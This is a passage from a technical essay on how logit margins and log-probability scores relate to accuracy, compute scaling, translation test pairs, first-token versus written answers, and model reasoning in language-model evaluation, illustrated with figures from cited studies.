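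At each step, they measured how closely a question's score followed training compute across a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, the rank correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. The second step converts log-probabilities to probabilities, which keeps their order and so leaves the rank correlation unchanged. The share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40% at the third step and further at the fourth.

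The loss occurs when the wrong options enter the calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the correct answer has a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has all of the remaining 0.6, the model answers incorrectly. The gold margin is log(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69 in the first case and log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 in the second.

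Part of Schaeffer and colleagues' result also applies to margins, which they didn't test. The formula in the first section shows that the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options rises whenever its margin against all rivals together rises. The two scores therefore put models in the same order on every question and have the same rank correlation with computation, so the 40% figure also holds for that margin.

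Changes in the probabilities of the wrong options don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is close enough to overtake the correct answer, and we can't tell how often that happens from the average probability of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability of each option, but it did not restore the link with computation either.

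The probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as models grew. If a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.04 and that of its main rival from 0.005 to 0.06, it becomes four times as likely to produce the correct answer, but its margin falls from 0.69 to −0.41. The model may have learned what kind of answer fits the question without learning which one is true.

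Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options rise together. But they haven't shown that anyone can forecast the wrong options' probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude even among cases where the correct answer has the same probability. The strong correlation at the first step shows only that bigger models assign a higher probability to the correct answer's wording, which isn't the same as choosing it over a good alternative.

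*DataDecide* (2025) tests how well small models trained on different collections of text can predict which collection would produce the best large model. It compares scores by how often they lead to the right choice. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, did best or tied for best after an adjustment for length in characters. Accuracy and two scores that penalise probability on wrong answers, one of them a margin, did no better.

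The total probability worked surprisingly well, given that it also rises when a model gives more probability to wrong answers. A plausible reason is that small models can barely tell the options apart, so their margins are mostly noise, while the total still reflects how well a model has learned to predict text of that kind.

The ranking of the scores tended to change closer to the target size. On some tasks, the two simple probabilities did not become more useful at larger sizes, and sometimes became less useful. Margins and accuracy improved, and tended to overtake them once the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's computation. The best score for choosing training data therefore depends on how far the developer has to extrapolate. *DataDecide* tests only whether the scores put the training collections in the right order, so its results do not make a margin of 2 in one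 model equivalent to a margin of 2 in another.

### Which comparisons the remedies allow

Researchers can adjust margins in several ways before comparing them. The table shows what still changes each measure if researchers recalculate it each time.

| Measure | Changes if a constant is added to every logit? | Changes if every logit doubles? | Changes if the rivals become closer? | What it can compare |
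|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw margin | No | Yes | Yes | Answers to similar questions within one model |
| Probability margin | No | Yes | Yes | Gaps in probability where the answer sets are alike |
| Rank within a task | No | No | Only if the order changes | Answers within a task, or two models' orderings of the same questions |
| AUROC | No | No | It can | How well margins separate right from wrong in each task |
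| Margin divided by noise | No | No | Yes | Resistance to one kind of disturbance |
| Ratio of raw logits | Yes | No | Yes | Little beyond one model with a stable offset |

*Probability margins* have the same limits in every task, which makes them look more comparable than they are. An answer that leads its only rival by 1.2 logits has a probability margin of 0.54. If it leads nine equal rivals by 1.2 logits, its probability is 0.27 and each rival's is 0.08, so the margin is only 0.19. A test with ten options therefore tends to show smaller probability margins than a test with two. To compare how likely answers are to be right, it is better to fit a temperature on each task and use the corrected probabilities.

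*Ranks within a task* replace each margin with its position among the model's other margins on that task. In the decision model that *Sirius-Tiamat* tested, the median margin was 5.7 on familiar questions and 0.7 on public benchmarks. A margin of 2 is in the lower half of the first group and the upper half of the second. Ranks help a developer choose which answers to check first in each group. They can't show which group is safer overall, because half of the answers in every group are below the median.

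AUROC depends only on the order of the margins, so a researcher can calculate it separately for grammar and arithmetic and compare the results. Pooling the tasks first can give a misleading result. Suppose wrong and right answers have margins of 1 and 2 on one task, and 5 and 6 on another. AUROC is a perfect 1 on each. If the tasks are the same size and half the answers in each are right, the combined AUROC is only 0.75, because right answers on the first task have smaller margins than wrong answers on the second.

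Mixing two tasks can also produce a combined AUROC well above 0.5 even if margins don't predict correctness within either task. This can happen when one task is easier and has larger margins. The simulated score discussed earlier similarly reached an AUROC of 0.83 without depending on the answers.

*Margins divided by noise* are useful for comparing robustness. If compression adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to a margin of 6, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a margin of 2, the margins are 2 and 4 standard deviations from zero. Under the random-noise model of compression, the answer with the larger margin is then more likely to flip, with a 2.3% chance compared with 0.003%. Doubling all the logits would double both the margin and the noise, so the ratio would stay the same. The result applies only to the disturbance that the researcher measured, and a model whose answer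 survives rounding may still change it under pressure from a persistent user.

Comparing changes in logit difference with a random baseline can reverse their ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared each change with the changes from random sets of the same number of components. The nine shared components raised the logit difference by 1.34 on coloured objects and by 0.99 on Greater-Than. But the Greater-Than change was at least 5 standard deviations from the random average, while the coloured objects change was just under 3.

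Dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make a minor effect look huge. Two components raised the Greater-Than score by only 0.32, but this was 79.5 standard deviations from the random average. That is very strong evidence that the effect isn't due to chance, but the effect is still small.

Kisako and colleagues warn of a similar problem with a different denominator. They run part of a model on the original input, feed the rest signals from an altered input, and express the result as a fraction of the gap between the full model's scores on the two inputs. If the full model scores 3.0 on the original input and −3.0 on the altered one, and the partial model scores 2.4, the fraction is (2.4 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.9. If the full model scores 0.2 and −0.1 and the partial model scores 0.5, the fraction is (0.5 + 0.1) / 0.3 = 2.0, although the partial model's score is only 0.3 higher than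 the full model's on the original input. They therefore advise readers to check the unscaled values too.

*The ratio of raw logits* is the remedy that *MARS* proposes. In the method it speeds up, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. *MARS* accepts the large model's second choice if its logit is more than 0.9 times that of the first. This is the same as requiring the margin to be less than a tenth of the top logit, so the permitted margin grows with that logit:

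| Top logit | Margin below which *MARS* accepts the second choice | Odds of first choice over second at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 55 to 1 |

*MARS* presents this as an advantage, because the ratio doesn't change when all logits grow by the same factor. With logits of 10.0 and 8.8, the ratio is 0.88. Doubling both leaves it at 0.88, but the odds of the first choice over the second rise from 3.3 to 1 to 11 to 1. Adding a constant has the opposite effect, as the first section showed. Subtracting 9 from the original logits, for example, gives 1.0 and −0.2, so the ratio falls to −0.2 while the odds stay at 3.3 to 1. In general, adding k to every logit turns the ratio into

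(z₂ + k) / (z₁ + k) = 1 − (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ + k)

which approaches 1 as k grows, whatever the margin. The ratio therefore ignores a change that affects the probabilities and responds to one that doesn't.

The method may still work well for its original purpose of speeding up generation. With Vicuna-13B, its average speed-up over ordinary generation was 3.74 times, compared with 3.12 times for the best rival method. A threshold can save time if it suits one model's usual logits, even if it doesn't measure confidence on a common scale.

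Dividing the margin by the standard deviation of the logits would avoid the problem with added constants. The four logits in the first section, 5.0, 3.8, 2.0 and 1.0, have a standard deviation of about 1.55, so the adjusted margin is 1.2 / 1.55 = 0.77. It stays the same if every logit rises by 10 or doubles. With a whole vocabulary, though, the standard deviation depends mostly on thousands of tokens that are not plausible answers. The adjusted margin would also shrink if a researcher replaced a distant rival with a close one, just as the original margin would.

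## Does preferring one given answer predict what the model will write?

A model's preference for one given answer often predicts what it will write, but only if the given answers resemble what it would write by itself. A margin ranks only the answers an evaluator supplied, so it may not predict well what a user will see if the model would write something quite different.

### Two given translations and a third that the system writes

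Sennrich acknowledged this limit when he introduced his translation pairs. In his example about uncertain timing, a system may pass the test by scoring "unsicher" above "sicher" but then lose the negation by translating the sentence as "der Zeitpunkt steht fest" ("the date is fixed").

The opposite happened with a system that wrote German letter by letter. The English sentence was "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half."

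| German sentence | Cost (lower is more probable) |
|---|---|
| Human translation: "Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski." | 0.551 |
| Altered copy, with the plural verb "hatten" | 0.507 |
| The system's own translation: "Robert Lewandowski hatte in der ersten Hälfte die besten Möglichkeiten." | 0.046 |

The system failed the test because it preferred the plural verb, but the verb in its own translation is correct. The human translation puts the object first, so the plural "Gelegenheiten" stands where a subject usually would. If the score is the negative log-probability per character, as the scoring method implies, the system's own translation is roughly 10¹⁴ times as likely as the human one, so the test compared two sentences that the system would almost never write.

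Other failures did predict the output. In a sentence about the Swedish football league, the same system scored a plural verb above the correct singular, and its own translation also had a plural verb. Sennrich adds that scores for sentences a system is unlikely to write can still matter, because some translation tools make a system continue text that a person has started.

### False alarms from human translations

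Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, examined how often contrastive tests give false alarms. They tested for two errors that translation systems almost never make. One was replacing a noun with "Ding" ("thing"), as people sometimes do in casual speech. The other was using the genitive case after a preposition that requires the dative, a mistake people make when they try too hard to sound correct. For comparison, they tested for two errors that systems do make, dropping the prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

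They ran the tests on a large translation system and on a small "distilled" one, which had learned from the large system's translations instead of human ones. They first built the pairs from human translations, as Sennrich had done, and then from the output of four commercial translation systems. The table shows how often each system preferred the wrong version:

| Error | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Small system, human text | Small system, machine text |
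|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by "Ding" | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Genitive instead of dative | 4.6% | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| "un-" dropped | 6.0% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Clause left out | 24.5% | 12.3% | 28.7% | 13.7% |

The small system's actual translations do not show two problems that the human-text results alone might suggest: that it sometimes writes "Ding" for no reason and that it often uses the wrong case.

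The false alarms arise because human translations are more varied and noisier than machine translations. Under teacher forcing, the system has to score each word after wording it would not have produced. In one example, the English sentence said that a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. The small system's own translation had a mean log-probability of −0.09 per token. The human translator had used less predictable words for "committee" and "appointment", and that translation scored −3.61. Replacing the word for "appointment" with "Ding" raised the score to −2.34, so the system seemed to prefer "Ding" by 1.27 per token. In the pair built from a machine translation, the correct version scored −0.09 and the "Ding" version −1.25, a margin of 1.16 in the right direction.

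Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far a test set is from a system's own output. For each pair, they subtract the score of the sentence the system preferred from the score of the system's own translation, then average over the set. Across the four tests, the small system's gap was 2.5 to 2.8 with human text and 0.7 to 1.1 with machine text. They recommend the measure for comparing test sets on one system but not for comparing systems, whose scores may be on different scales.

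Part of the improvement may come from easier sentences. Vamvas and Sennrich kept a machine translation only if it shared the relevant words with the human one, which reduced the genitive test from 3,404 pairs to 635 and the "un-" test from 408 to 180. Machine translations also tend to avoid difficult constructions. In one case, the human translator used a rare preposition meaning "along with", while the machine used "and", which left no case ending to get wrong. Vamvas and Sennrich consider this bias desirable, since a system can't make a mistake in a construction it never uses. The "Ding" test is the clearest evidence for their method, because the small system's false alarms fell by three quarters even though the test stayed almost the same size (18,647 and 18,659 pairs).

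The failures on missing clauses probably reflect a real weakness. A stronger system chose correctly at least 99.8% of the time on the seven other tests with machine text, but only 87.1% of the time on this one. Length normalisation may explain some of these failures, because removing a clause with unpredictable words can raise the text's mean score.

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will write, and human-written pairs for testing how well it handles text unlike its own.

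### The same gap in language models

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found an even larger gap with facts that change over time. They asked four models who held offices such as head of state or chief executive, and selected cases in which a model preferred the former holder by default but the newer one when the question included a date. Starting the prompt with a year made the models score the newer name above the older one in 61% to 81% of these cases. But when the models wrote freely after such a prompt, they gave the newer name only 1% to 15% of the time. They usually gave neither name, instead naming someone else or writing something like a definition.

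Qwen-2.5-7B gave the older name in 26% of cases and the newer one in 15%, although this test had only 39 cases. All four models were trained only to predict text, so the gap may be smaller in models also trained to answer questions.

The choice of measure can also affect which model looks better. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B assigned clearly higher probabilities to the reference answers than Qwen2.5-3B did, but the two models' own answers overlapped with the references about equally. Overlap is an imperfect measure too, because each question had only one reference, and a good answer in different words would score poorly.

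### First letters and written answers

On multiple-choice tests, evaluators often compare the probabilities of the option letters at the first token of the reply. A chat model, however, may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the highest-scoring letter with the option chosen in the written reply. These are their results on MMLU:

| Chat model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
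|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

These models are from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The difference in accuracy was much smaller than the rate of disagreement, as it was with compression. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods gave different answers to 15.1% of the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 0.8 points.

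Telling the models to begin with a single letter did not remove the mismatch, and including an example reply in the prompt could make it worse. When the example ended with "Answer: C", C was the highest-scoring first letter on about 85% of opinion questions for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to begin with a letter. Its written answers were more evenly spread. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet the first-token method still assigned it an answer to each one.

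When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, written answers also changed less than first-token answers in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt too, except in one Mistral model, where the first token usually matched the written answer and the two were about equally robust.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead. It may not be an option letter, or it may be one by accident, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The paper proposes writing the opening words of the reply for the model, so that an option letter becomes the natural next token.

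### Comparing answers that the model is not about to give

A margin does not reveal this problem, because it can be the same whether the options together hold nearly all of the probability or almost none.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a case in which the permitted replies had almost no probability. They gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on the passage, including the question's instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. They then asked how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, and permitted only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as a reply. In 118 of 120 tests, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵.

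Rescaling those five probabilities to add up to 1 still produced a normal-looking forecast of whether a reader (the same model working from the note alone) would answer correctly. But averaged over three Qwen3 models, the AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", AUROC rose to 0.615. The forecasts were still poor, with a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%.

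A low total probability does not always make a margin useless, though. Guo and colleagues also tested lm-polygraph, a software library that asks a model whether a proposed answer is true and reads the log-probability of the word "True". The Qwen3 models were usually about to write a letter instead. These are the average AUROCs for three ways of scoring whether the proposed answer was correct:

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
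|---|---|---|
| "True" alone | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" compared with "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" compared with "B", after opening words | 0.632 | 0.868 |

On TriviaQA, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, but comparing them worked almost as well as the best method. A plausible reason is that the probability of "True" alone depends mostly on whether the model is about to write a word or a letter. This affects both words, so it largely cancels in the margin.

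A low total is therefore a reason to check a score against real outcomes, not proof that the score has failed. Guo and colleagues advise evaluators to add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, look at the most probable token, and read what the model goes on to write. The options must also begin with different tokens. If a space before each number is a token of its own, all five numbers get the same first-token score.

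Written answers can be misleading too. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. Switching between log-probabilities and written answers changed a model's score by a median of 2.8 points and by as much as 40.9. One benchmark cut off every reply at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced before giving any answer. Fixing this and related settings raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 points.

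*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defends log-probabilities partly because the evaluator does not have to find the answer in a longer text and the result does not depend on random sampling. This makes a score easier to reproduce, but not more representative of what a user would see.

### Asking the model which answer is better

An evaluator can also show the model both answers and ask which is better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this approach with measuring the model's probabilities directly in tests of linguistic knowledge. Direct measurement generally gave better results, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply to such a question is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

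A model may give "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here" but choose the wrong sentence when asked which is grammatical. The margin is then better evidence than the written reply of what the model has learned about subject-verb agreement, but the reply is better evidence of how it would perform as a grammar checker.

### Margins during reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the first token of its reply may be almost unrelated to the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma4-31B gave its most probable first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most probable 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, a margin of about 15 logits. Yet the model solved nearly as many problems when it was forced to start with other tokens from its top 20.

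The margin between possible answers also depends on when it is measured. Kumaran and colleagues note that a reasoning model has no well-defined answer logit before it commits to an answer, and that the margin saturates once the answer appears in the text. For Gemini Flash 3, they therefore cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, although individual answers may still have changed.

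Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, traced these changes by interrupting models after every sentence of their reasoning and making them answer immediately. They counted a change as short-lived if the model returned to its previous answer within a few sentences. They report about three short-lived changes per piece of reasoning on multiple-choice and numerical questions, but the rate varied a great deal by task. The ranges below cover four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two reasoning settings:

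| Task | Short-lived changes per question | Questions on which the answer never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.0 to 2.3 | 50% to 68% |
| Numerical answer | 3.4 to 5.8 | 8% to 31% |
| Writing a search query | 0.1 to 0.4 | 53% to 88% |
| Choosing a tool | 0.0 to 0.4 | 87% to 99% |

On the multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable option at each point, so whenever the recorded option changed, the margin between two options had changed sign. Suppose C leads B by 0.4 after the tenth sentence, B leads by 0.2 after the eleventh, and C leads again after the twelfth. A researcher who stops the reasoning after the eleventh sentence will record the wrong preference, and the small margin is the only indication that it might not last.

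The numerical results may miss some changes, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable token, which for Qwen3 is a single digit.

Cutting the reasoning off late usually avoids the short-lived changes of answer. Even on harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, the models wrote on average between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after the last change. If Gemini behaves similarly, a cut at 90% would usually come after that change. But nobody can tell during the reasoning whether a change is the last one. When Datta and colleagues trained a simple detector to stop Qwen3-4B early, it saved about 500 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by up to 2%.

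A late margin has a different weakness, because it depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose a model is equally likely to follow two lines of reasoning. After one, it gives answer A a probability of 0.999, and after the other, it gives B the same probability. Each run ends with a margin of about 6.9, which looks very secure, but across runs the model gives each answer half the time. An evaluator has to run the whole reasoning several times to find this out.

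### When log-probabilities are unavailable

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. Access to commercial models is more limited and varies even within one company. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the option letters. Berriche and colleagues report that the interfaces for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not provide the log-probabilities they needed. Evaluators should check what each model's interface provides before they design a test around margins.

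A list of the 20 most likely tokens can still give a lower limit on a margin. If "A" has a log-probability of −0.1, the twentieth token has −9.0 and "B" is not on the list, then the log-probability of "B" is at most −9.0, so the margin is at least 8.9.

An evaluator without log-probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Huang and Zhang did with their moral stories. This measures what users see, including the effects of different lines of reasoning, but confirming a large margin requires a very large sample. If all n answers agree, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a different answer is below about 3/n. With 300 identical answers, this upper limit is 1%, which corresponds to log-odds of at least 4.6. Showing that the log-odds are at least 10 would take about 66,000 identical answers to a single question.
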